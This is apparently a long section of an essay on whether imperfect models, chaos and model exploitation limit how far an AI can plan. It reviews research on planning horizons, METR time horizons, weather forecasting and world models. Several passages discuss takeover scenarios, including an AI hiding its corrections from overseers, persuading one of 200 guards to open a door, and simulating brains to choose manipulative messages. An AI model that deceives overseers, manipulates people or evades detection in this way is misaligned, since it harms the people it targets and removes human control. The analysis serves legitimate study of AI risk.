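So there should be a best planning horizon, and it should depend on how good the model is. Jiang and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2015, which Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate and extend. A planner that multiplies the weight of later rewards by γ at each step effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, for example 10 steps if γ = 0.9. Let *T* be the effective horizon of the real task, *h* the shorter horizon that the planner uses, and η the uncertainty that remains in a model learned from limited data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can rewrite the theorem as

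loss from planning ≤ (*T* − *h*) + 2*h*(*h* − 1)η.

The first part is the loss from looking too few steps ahead, which disappears once the horizon is as long as the task requires. The second part is the loss from errors in the model, which grows roughly with the square of the horizon. If we treat η as fixed, the sum is smallest when *h* is about 1/(4η) + ½. That gives about 25 steps for η = 0.01 and between 5 and 6 for η = 0.05. These values minimize an upper bound on the loss, so the best horizon in a particular task may well be longer.

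The term η shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a planner needs about four times as much data to plan twice as far ahead. Khetarpal and colleagues illustrate this in a random world with 10 states and two actions. As the number of samples for each action in each state rose from 5 to 50, the loss fell and the best horizon grew.

Good background knowledge had the same effect as more data. Mixing the true average of a family of related worlds into the model let the planner look further ahead with as few as five samples. How far ahead a planner can look therefore depends heavily on whether a new situation resembles old ones.

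The best horizon can also vary within one task. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested a maze of four rooms with a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. A method that used the same horizon everywhere failed to learn. Another method estimated the model's accumulated error at each location and gave less weight to long predictions where that error was high. It did better than both the fixed-horizon method and one that used no model. An AI that could estimate its own errors like this could plan far ahead in areas it understood well, such as logistics, and less far ahead in areas it understood less well, such as public opinion. It would have to learn those errors from experience, as the agent in the maze did.

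### LeCun's argument about long outputs

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument about language models, which write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and base each on the ones before. If each token has a probability *e* of being a fatal mistake, an output of *n* tokens is correct with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the usual example of a 1% error rate per token. At that rate, an output of 100 tokens is correct only 37% of the time, and an output of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. The same calculation would apply to the steps of a plan.

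The formula assumes that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent and that they are never corrected. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that language models' errors are not independent, since a model that misreads an instruction early on tends to get everything that depends on it wrong. The formula can therefore underestimate how many answers are free of errors. If 1% of tokens are wrong on average, but only because one answer in a hundred is entirely wrong, the other 99% of answers have no errors.

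One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found that models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they wrote out the whole number, but did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for such an effect, in which the failure rate at step *t* is about *q*(1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1), where *q* is the rate at the first step and *c* measures how much earlier errors matter. With invented values of *q* = 1% and *c* = 0.02, the failure rate would reach 7% by step 100. This effect makes a flawed output harder to correct, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless one, which depends only on what happens before the first mistake.

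*Beyond Exponential Decay* objects mainly that most tokens hardly matter. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has only 50 where a mistake would be serious, and each of those has a 1% chance of error, the answer avoids serious mistakes about 61% of the time. The probability of success still falls exponentially, but with the number of key decisions rather than the length of the text. The distinction between key tokens and the rest resembles the one between decision-relevant and total error.

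Fixing mistakes helps in a similar way. If a system catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, an error rate of 1% becomes an effective rate of 0.1%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The chance falls back to 37% only after about 1,000 steps. LeCun's formula therefore sets a limit only for a given value of *e*, and his argument holds only if *e* cannot become much smaller.

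### A test on METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known data on how success falls as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long human experts need to complete it. A model with a 50% *time horizon* of one hour should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert one hour. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve relating the probability of success to the logarithm of the time experts need.

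If a model failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, its 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate would give it an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

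Claude Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict. On the curve through the two measured points, its success rate at four times the 50% horizon would be about 31%, compared with 6% under a constant failure rate.

This pattern could mean that the model repairs its mistakes, but differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length can produce it on their own. Suppose a model's failure rate is constant within each half of a set of tasks, and it has a 50% chance of success on one-hour tasks in one half and on 24-hour tasks in the other. The 50% horizon for the whole set would be 3.4 hours and the 80% horizon 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.2. METR's data are therefore evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but they do not show which of LeCun's assumptions is wrong.

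The growth in horizons is harder to reconcile with a fixed ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Under the constant-rate formula, the failure rate per minute of human time would have fallen by a factor of 180 in three years.

The newest figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, and METR warns that it cannot reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger task set and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new results fell inside the earlier ranges. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake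 had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices. Even if Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon fell by the full 20% and its 80% horizon stayed the same, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would rise only to 0.12.

Human time is also a poor measure of the number of steps in a task. An expert may spend an hour on two hundred routine edits or on one difficult idea, and an AI may divide the same work into different steps. A model with a longer horizon could therefore be making fewer mistakes per step, correcting more of them, or taking fewer steps.

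The tasks are also more forgiving than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and very few penalize a single mistake. A programmer whose code fails a test can try again, but a plan to defeat an army would face opponents who react, and some of its mistakes would be final. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* adds that we can learn little about reliability from a 50% success rate and that there are no curves for 95% or 99%. Those curves would be the relevant ones for a plan that gets only one attempt.

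Evidence from real workplaces suggests the same. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

### How much does long-term planning add?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman ask whether being better at long plans would give an AI much of an advantage. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields and that someone might build an AI with long-term goals. But they argue that such an AI would compete with humans aided by short-term AI systems that write their software, design their products and find holes in their security. To take control, it would have to beat the humans and their AI systems together.

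They define short-term work as work that people can judge when it is finished, such as a bridge design or a program. People can judge a long-term strategy, such as a plan to raise a company's value over ten years, only over those ten years. Their central claim is that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon gets longer. At first a better forecaster beats a simple rule by a wide margin. Further ahead everyone's errors grow, until even the best forecaster does no better than the simple rule and more intelligence no longer improves prediction. A strategy with many branching moves and countermoves works in chess but would soon be useless in a world this unpredictable. They therefore expect an AI engineer to have a much larger advantage over a human engineer than an AI chief executive would have over a human one.

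Barak and Edelman argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above the mean. They cite cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6.

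The same data also provide some evidence for the opposite view. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, so scores rose with company size. People also choose leaders for many reasons besides intelligence, so we can't infer from leaders' average score how much a far more intelligent leader would achieve.

Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term skill is hard to train. If an agent gets a reward only at the end, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of ever seeing the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% chance per step, only 0.6% of attempts would get through 100 steps. This argument applies LeCun's formula to training, and it has the same weakness if the agent can back out of dead ends or earn rewards along the way. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading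 language model and reinforcement learning had had little success outside games. Models have since learned to complete software tasks that take people hours, but Barak and Edelman meant strategies that take years, which METR's tasks do not test.

One reader of the essay replied that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. Another objected to how they divide up occupations, arguing that many executives care mainly about the next quarter, while scientists follow research programmes for decades. For example, Hamilton outlined an approach to the Poincaré conjecture that Perelman turned into a proof much later.

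A further reply is that an agent using closed-loop planning can pursue a distant goal without predicting the distant future. Small advantages still add up. A gambler with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 equal, independent bets will finish ahead about 98% of the time, although he cannot predict any of them. Similarly, an AI that made slightly better decisions every week could end up far ahead after ten years without a ten-year plan.

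Barak and Edelman can reply that humans with short-term AI would also make better weekly decisions. This reply succeeds only if people can use their AI systems as quickly and as well as the long-term AI uses its own, and if those systems really work for them.

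## Chaotic systems: what cannot be forecast and what can be controlled

In the simulation lemma, a model's errors add up from step to step, but in a chaotic system they multiply. An error too small for any instrument to detect can therefore soon determine the outcome, even if the model's rules are exactly right. This is the best evidence for premise 2 of the first objection, that no AI can accurately predict the systems a large plan depends on.

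### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) analyzes an idealized pinball table in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three round disks of radius *R* stand in a triangle, with gaps of length *L* between them. The ball rolls without friction and loses no speed when it bounces, and the player wants to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible. Comparing two balls that travel in the same direction on paths a tiny distance *d* apart shows how an aiming error grows.

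1. The balls hit the first disk at slightly different points. A ball whose path passes a distance *b* from the disk's centre hits the surface at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. A difference of *d* in *b* therefore makes a difference of *d*/(*R* cos θ) in the angle.
2. Each ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the angle between the two outgoing paths is twice that difference, or 2*d*/(*R* cos θ).
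3. The balls travel at least a distance *L* before they reach another disk. By then they are at least 2*Ld*/(*R* cos θ) apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the gap between them has grown by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*.

With *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, that factor is 5. After *N* bounces the error is at least 5^*N* times its original size. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces (5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m). That is more than the radius of a disk, so when one ball hits a disk in the centre, the other can miss it completely.

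Better measurement helps very little. A player who starts five times more precisely, at 2 × 10⁻¹¹ m, reaches the same error of 2.4 cm after 13 bounces, only one bounce later. A camera that locates the ball to within 0.1 mm is precise enough to predict three bounces, and making it a million times more precise would extend that to eleven.

Heninger takes an atom's width as the limit because, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, knowing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. This effect is much weaker for anything as heavy as a pinball than he suggests. If the uncertainty principle were the only limit, the same formula would give about 22 predictable bounces for an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, although the motion of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably make the forecast fail sooner. His conclusion still holds, because predicting ten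 more bounces requires about ten million times more precision.

### The limit of weather forecasts

The atmosphere may be even harder to forecast than the pinball table, where an error grows by the same factor however small it is. In the atmosphere, errors in small, fast features such as gusts grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems, and then spread to the large ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, and it implies a limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however precise the measurements.

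Estimates of that limit have changed a little. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week figure to a 1966 report, which found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Newer work reviewed in the paper suggests that cutting the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In detailed simulations, errors stop growing after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of the random error, can extend the limit to about 23 days.

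Machine learning has improved forecasts within these limits. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from AIFS, a system trained on past weather. In July, it added a version that produces many forecasts at once. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, this gives up to one extra day of warning. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength.

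The gains are also uneven. Haiden (2026) found that AIFS's five-day temperature forecasts typically had 10 to 20% fewer large errors in winter outside the tropics, but were not always better in Europe. Gascón, Haiden and Vannière call its ability to predict extreme events an open question. The new method found regularities that decades of physics-based forecasting had missed, but gained at most about a day.

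Part of this success may come from leaving out fast-changing details. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, because very small errors grow far more slowly in them than in physics-based models. To find out why, they used a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at the finest time steps reproduced the rapid growth of errors. One trained only on the slow variables, at ten times longer intervals, did not, but its forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate.

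Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, an AI model with versions that use different time steps. The version that predicts 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that predicts one hour at a time. The hourly version also has to chain 24 predictions for each day, so ordinary compounding error may explain some of the drop. Still, the toy atmosphere shows that a less complete simulation can be a better forecaster. A network can learn how gusts affect storms on average without tracking each gust, which avoids the errors that tracking would introduce. Critics who say that an AI could not simulate the world in enough detail therefore still need to show that more detail would help it.

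*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI weather models also fail to capture the rapid early growth of very small errors. We cannot use a model in which tiny errors hardly grow to work out how far ahead the real atmosphere could be forecast from nearly perfect measurements, so we should not conclude from such models that the limit has disappeared.

Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted its starting data for dates throughout 2020 to bring its forecasts closer to the weather that followed. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. Forecasts fitted over 32 days still had some skill at day 33. When the researchers gave the adjusted data to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, so a large part of the adjustment probably made up for GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim needed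 to know the following weeks' weather to find the adjustments, and they say nobody yet knows whether such starting data can be found in time for a real forecast.

### From prediction to skill

Heninger argues that without predictions, a pinball player cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well, so chaos limits the abilities of any intelligence that has to deal with it. He acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others. He explains that professionals avoid the part of the table where the motion is chaotic by catching the ball with a flipper, then aiming it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers.

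The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this explanation refutes the conclusion. The calculation shows how long anyone can predict a ball among three disks, but a player is trying to score points, and experts can score for a very long time by keeping the ball where it is predictable. Branwen also pointed out that Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion from 120 bounces as from 12. The calculation does not measure the highest possible score, so it cannot show that the ceiling on skill is low.

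Branwen is right about the score, because the calculation limits only one way of playing. How many points a player loses by avoiding that way depends on whether the table offers a safer way to score. Some tables make safe scoring harder. Heninger mentions ramps that release extra balls after a few uses, and guesses that designers added them to bring back the chaos and make the game more interesting.

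Human opponents could do the same to an AI. If a guard chooses his patrol route by rolling dice, no burglar, however intelligent, can predict tonight's route. The burglar can still learn how often each door is unguarded, or look for a way in that doesn't depend on the route. Randomness protects people best when every way for an attacker to succeed depends on the random outcome, and it is hard to arrange a whole society like that.

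### Correcting the ball after every bounce

A player with better tools would not have to avoid the disks. Suppose a camera measures the ball's position to within 0.1 mm, and a magnet under the table can nudge the ball. As in Heninger's calculation, we assume the initial direction is exactly right and use the smallest growth factor, 5. The ball's error grows fivefold with each bounce if nothing corrects it after the first measurement, but it grows for only one bounce at a time if the magnet returns the ball to within 0.1 mm of the intended path after every bounce.

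| Bounce | Error if left alone | Error if corrected after every bounce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 2 | 2.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 3 | 12.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 4 | 62.5 mm | 0.5 mm |

By the fourth bounce, the uncorrected error is three times the disk's radius, so nobody can predict which disk the ball will hit next, or whether it will hit one at all. With nudges of about half a millimetre, a controller can keep the ball going for a thousand bounces, because it only has to predict one bounce ahead.

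This is closed-loop planning with an extra requirement, because the agent must be able to push the system back as well as see where it is. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), written by Heninger and Aysja Johnson for AI Impacts, gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller's inputs must be of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and they must arrive faster than the errors grow. A ball moving at one metre per second crosses a 5 cm gap in a twentieth of a second, which is too fast for a person to react, but a camera and a computer could react in time. An ordinary player has only the flippers, which cannot reach a ball among the disks, so Heninger's limit applies to her in full.

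The less often the magnet acts, the larger each correction has to be. It has to correct 2.5 mm if it acts only after every second bounce, and 12.5 mm if it acts only after every third. If it waits for the fourth, the ball may already be gone. Branwen argues more generally that speed, accurate prediction and powerful means of acting can partly replace one another. His example is the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, which would escape within milliseconds if fast and fairly simple control systems did not hold it in place.

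The physicists Ditto, Rauseo and Spano demonstrated this kind of control in *Experimental Control of Chaos* (1990), using a thin metal ribbon that stood upright and became stiffer or softer as the magnetic field around it changed. In an oscillating field the ribbon swayed chaotically. Such motion keeps passing close to repeating patterns but never settles into one, because any small deviation grows. The researchers waited until the ribbon came close to a repeating pattern, then made a small change to the field on each cycle to push the ribbon back towards that pattern. They had no equations for the ribbon and worked out the right changes from recordings of its movement. They could hold it in a sway that repeated every cycle or one that repeated every two cycles, and switch between the two at will.

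Such small changes were enough because the ribbon is sensitive, and the same sensitivity makes its motion hard to forecast. But the method selects among patterns the ribbon already comes close to on its own, and it works only while somebody keeps watching and adjusting.

These requirements are harder to meet in the systems the first objection concerns. A central bank has rough control over an economy because it can adjust interest rates every few weeks, even without a reliable forecast of the economy years ahead. But its statistics arrive late, its main tool acts slowly, and recessions still happen. An AI might observe more and react sooner. If its plan were hostile, however, it would often have to hide its corrections, and people who discovered them could cut off the sensors, accounts or machines it was using. How well it could steer would depend on what access it had and how long it kept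 that access, which can't be derived from the mathematics of chaos.

### Would chaos rule out human plans too?

A large plan can work even if its author can't predict every chaotic system that affects it, as human plans show. The Allies spent more than a year preparing the invasion of Normandy without knowing what the weather would be on the day. They picked a few dates in June 1944 with suitable tides and moonlight, and Eisenhower postponed the landing by a day when his forecasters warned of a storm. The plan needed a forecast for the next day or so, a fallback date and enough force to cope with rough seas.

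Someone who still thinks chaos would stop a superintelligence has to explain why it would stop only a superintelligence. One explanation would be that people have already found nearly all the usable regularities in the world, so what they can't predict is pure chaos. That is a much stronger claim than any calculation about pinball, and it would mean that human science and planning have little progress left to make. AIFS is modest evidence against this claim, because it found new regularities in one of the most thoroughly studied chaotic systems.

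In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson discuss Barak and Edelman's argument about long-term planning. They agree that extra intelligence brings smaller benefits where there is chaos, but think it unlikely that humans with narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

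They also list three reasons why the argument may be weaker than it looks. It is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, as when they design roads to keep traffic flowing. And in some systems a controller can choose which chaotic pattern will occur. Computers are an example of removing chaos. Their circuits push every voltage back towards a clear 0 or 1, so the effects of the random motion of electrons don't build up from one step to the next, and the same program gives the same answer each time.

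It is uncertain whether the economies and electorates in the first objection are chaotic at all. Traffic can flow chaotically, but the evidence for chaos in financial markets is disputed. Heninger and Johnson suggest that markets are unpredictable mainly because traders who find a pattern in prices trade on it until it disappears. An AI would be subject to that effect too, but it could profit from each pattern until its competitors caught up. Traders who find patterns first therefore have an advantage, while the atomic noise in a pinball machine limits every player equally.

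The original claim holds only as a set of limits on specific forecasts. No AI will ever be able to say at launch which disk an unaided pinball will hit on its fortieth bounce, or whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next spring. A plan that depends on such a forecast will work only by luck. Heninger and Johnson describe a story about superintelligence in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends in factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous, because the chain would include a chaotic system somewhere, and no intelligence could predict what came after it. An AI that could watch what happened and intervene again would not need such a chain. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that most people who worry about superintelligence do not base their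 case on stories like this one.

The limits on prediction might also give an AI a reason to change the world. Heninger and Johnson expect any intelligent planner to prefer less chaos, since plans are easier to make when events are predictable. They compare this to planned forests and cities, which are usually simpler than unplanned ones. This is somewhat worrying for people, because they are hard to predict.

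### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos may limit how precisely an AI could manipulate people. An AI might build a detailed simulation of someone's brain, test many messages on it, and send the real person the one that worked best. This method would fail if the brain amplifies atomic-scale noise. Even a copy as exact as physics allows would soon behave differently from the original, perhaps within a second, so its reactions would no longer predict the person's.

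There is good evidence of chaos in parts of nervous systems. In one experiment that AI Impacts reviews, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Up to 9 flashes per second, the retina responded the same way to every flash. Above 9, the response repeated every two flashes, and above 12, every four. Above 15, the response became chaotic. Single neurons can also fire steadily, rhythmically or chaotically, depending on conditions.

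The evidence is weaker for the whole brain. Scientists disagree about whether the electrical activity of a normal brain is chaotic or just noisy. Activity during an epileptic seizure is clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At one doubling every 0.4 seconds, an error grows about 33 million times in ten seconds. But a seizure is not typical of the brain activity behind people's decisions. Nor does anyone know whether atomic-scale noise affects behaviour, because it may average out at some level in between, such as the firing of neurons. Some brain activity becomes more orderly in response to the outside world. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the animal smells something it has learned.

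Heninger and Johnson conclude that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain. Doing so would require corrections more than once a second, including some made inside the skull with microscopic precision. They accept that many things about people are still predictable, and that rules of thumb about human behaviour might work better than a detailed simulation, as historical averages do for next month's weather. They find it plausible that the upper limit on how much people can be manipulated is fairly low. To check this, they propose looking at what the most skilled human brainwashers have achieved, which they had not yet done.

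But most manipulation doesn't require this kind of control. A swindler can't predict his victim's next sentence, but he can adjust his story once he hears it. He also doesn't need any particular victim. Suppose an AI wants one of 200 guards to open a door, and each has an independent 2% chance of agreeing. The AI can't tell which guards will agree, so it will probably fail if it has to rely on one of them, but if it can approach them all, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Chaos in the guards' brains would not change that figure. The AI's bigger problem would be that any guard who refuses might report the attempt before the AI reaches one who would agree.

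## When a planner exploits its model's mistakes

An AI might test thousands of messages on a simulated guard and send the best one to the real guard. Even if brains were not chaotic, that message might have scored best only because the simulation was wrong about it. When a planner chooses actions that look good only because its model is wrong about them, this is called *model exploitation*. It is some of the best support for the first objection, because a more powerful planner searches more options and so has more chances to find such an action.

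### The best-looking of many plans

Suppose every plan is worth 0, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of 100 estimates is about 2.5 on average, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9. If the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, it expects a large gain from a plan that is worth 0.

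This selection effect makes a longer search overestimate its chosen plan by more, but it does not by itself make that plan worse. Suppose the plans' true values also vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan is then worth, on average, half of what it appears to be worth. The best-looking of 100 plans appears to be worth 3.5 and is worth 1.8, while the best-looking of 10,000 appears to be worth 5.4 and is worth 2.7.

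Search does damage when the model makes larger errors about bad plans than about good ones. This is common, because most models learn from sensible behaviour and have little data about anything else. Suppose a planner has 100 familiar plans, whose true values vary around 0 as before, and its model estimates those values correctly. The planner also considers some odd plans, all worth −5, and the model's estimates of these have errors with a standard deviation of 3.

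| Odd plans considered | How often the planner picks an odd plan | Average true value of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 47% | −0.9 |
| 1,000 | 99% | −4.9 |

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina et al., 2026) describes the same danger in planners that predict the result of each action by generating a video. Comparing more actions makes the planner more likely to overestimate how well an action will work, especially one that is rare in the training data. Simulating each action several times averages out random noise but does not reduce the model's bias.

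### Searches that lose working plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether this happens to planners in current use. They used three world models released by other researchers, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, which work from camera images in the same way as those Min and colleagues studied. One planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to a goal image. It then samples 300 more around those and repeats this for 30 rounds. The other planner, MPPI, also samples many sequences, but gives more weight to those whose predicted results are closer to the goal.

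Researchers usually judge a planner only by what it finally does. Tian and colleagues ran in a simulator the plan from every round, always from the same starting point and without letting the agent replan. They counted a problem as lost if the planner had solved it in some round but its final plan failed. The table shows how many of the problems solved in some round were lost.

| Task and world model | Lost by CEM | Lost by MPPI |
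|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 64 of 122 (52%) | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 (14%) | 35 of 110 (32%) |
| Reacher, LeWM | 64 of 137 (47%) | – |
| Cube, LeWM | 25 of 152 (16%) | 25 of 151 (17%) |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 12 of 165 (7%) | 13 of 185 (7%) |
| PushT, LeWM | 15 of 178 (8%) | – |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 (6%) | – |
| PushT, DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | – |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | – |

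Tian and colleagues conclude that seven of these thirteen combinations, those in the first four rows, need repair. The clearest case is Wall, where the agent has to go through a door into another room. With DINO-WM and CEM, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the model predicted that the plans kept getting closer to the goal. On average, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidate plans carried over to the simulator after 10 rounds, but only 44% did after 20, so by then CEM was choosing mainly by the model's errors.

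The percentages in the table overstate the harm of searching longer, because they count the problems a planner loses but not those it gains in later rounds. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, CEM lost 16% of the problems it had solved at some point, but its overall success rate fell only from a peak of 68% to 64% at the end. The large drop on Wall came from an unusual error in the training data, where the recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. The model therefore misjudged how far each action would carry the agent. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, CEM's success rate rose to 82%, and it lost only 5% of the problems it had solved.

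The model's own predictions barely distinguished failing plans from working ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted distance to the goal scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and none of the other measures that Tian and colleagues tried scored above 0.63. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on Wall but not on Cube, where most of the misleading plans combined ordinary actions in a way the model mispredicted.

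Closed-loop planning recovered much of the lost performance. CEM solved 88% of the Wall problems when it searched for only 10 rounds and could make a second plan from wherever the first had left the agent.

### What the exploitability theorem proves

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether any imperfect model can avoid the problem altogether. Let *J*(π) be the value of a policy π in reality and *Ĵ*(π) its value according to the model. The model is *exploitable* if a planner may choose between two policies, π and π′, such that

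*J*(π) > *J*(π′) but *Ĵ*(π′) > *Ĵ*(π).

In other words, the model ranks the two policies in the opposite order from reality. The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. It excludes models that rank all the permitted policies exactly as reality does, and cases where every policy has the same value. Every other model is exploitable if the permitted policies include an *open set*, meaning some policy that gives every action a chance, together with all policies close enough to it. This condition holds if the planner may use any policy that depends only on the current state, only policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, or only policies that, in each state, pick one action at least, say, 99% of the time.

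The driver's routes show why it matters which policies are allowed. Suppose three routes take 20, 25 and 30 minutes, but her map gives 20, 27 and 27. The map ties the second and third routes, but it never ranks a slower route ahead of a faster one. If she can also choose at random, she could take the first route 40% of the time and the third 60%. This mixture takes 26 minutes on average, which is worse than always taking the second route. But the map gives 24.2 minutes for the mixture and 27 for the second route, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

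The proof generalizes this. If a small change to a policy raises its value in reality but lowers it in the model, or vice versa, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings must be identical.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. By definition, a model that ranks policies differently from reality must get some comparison wrong. The theorem adds that these errors can't all be harmless ties, so the model must somewhere prefer the worse of two policies. But the difference between the two may be tiny, and the planner may never choose either. The driver's map, for example, is exploitable, but she still takes the 20-minute route. The theorem also doesn't cover a planner that must choose from a finite list, such as the three routes without dice. The paper shows that on some finite lists every imperfect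 model reverses some pair, but nobody knows exactly which lists these are.

A second theorem covers only reversals that matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's error per step is at most δ in total variation, then reality and the model cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each, as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

[ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

For an error of 1% per step and a tolerance of 1 reward, the bound guarantees that plans of up to 11 steps are safe. For an error of 0.01%, the limit is 101 steps, so guaranteeing safety for a plan about ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times more accurate. The bound comes from the exact form of the simulation lemma and describes the worst case, so longer plans may also be safe.

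### A stronger optimizer without extra exploitation

In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) looked for exploitation and found no sign that a stronger optimizer made it worse. He trained world models on recorded data from two simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a series of goals without touching any hazards. He then compared MPPI and CEM with a planner that takes a sampled plan and works out how small changes to each action would improve it. One might expect this planner to be especially good at finding the model's mistakes.

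Every planner's plans earned about 2 less reward than predicted. The overestimates ranged from 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and from 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. They were no larger for the improved plans than for the sampled ones at 10 and 20 steps, and the slight difference at 30 steps was within the margin of error. But when the improvement method had no sampled plan to start from, it overestimated reward the most at 20 and 30 steps, and its plans hit hazards far more often.

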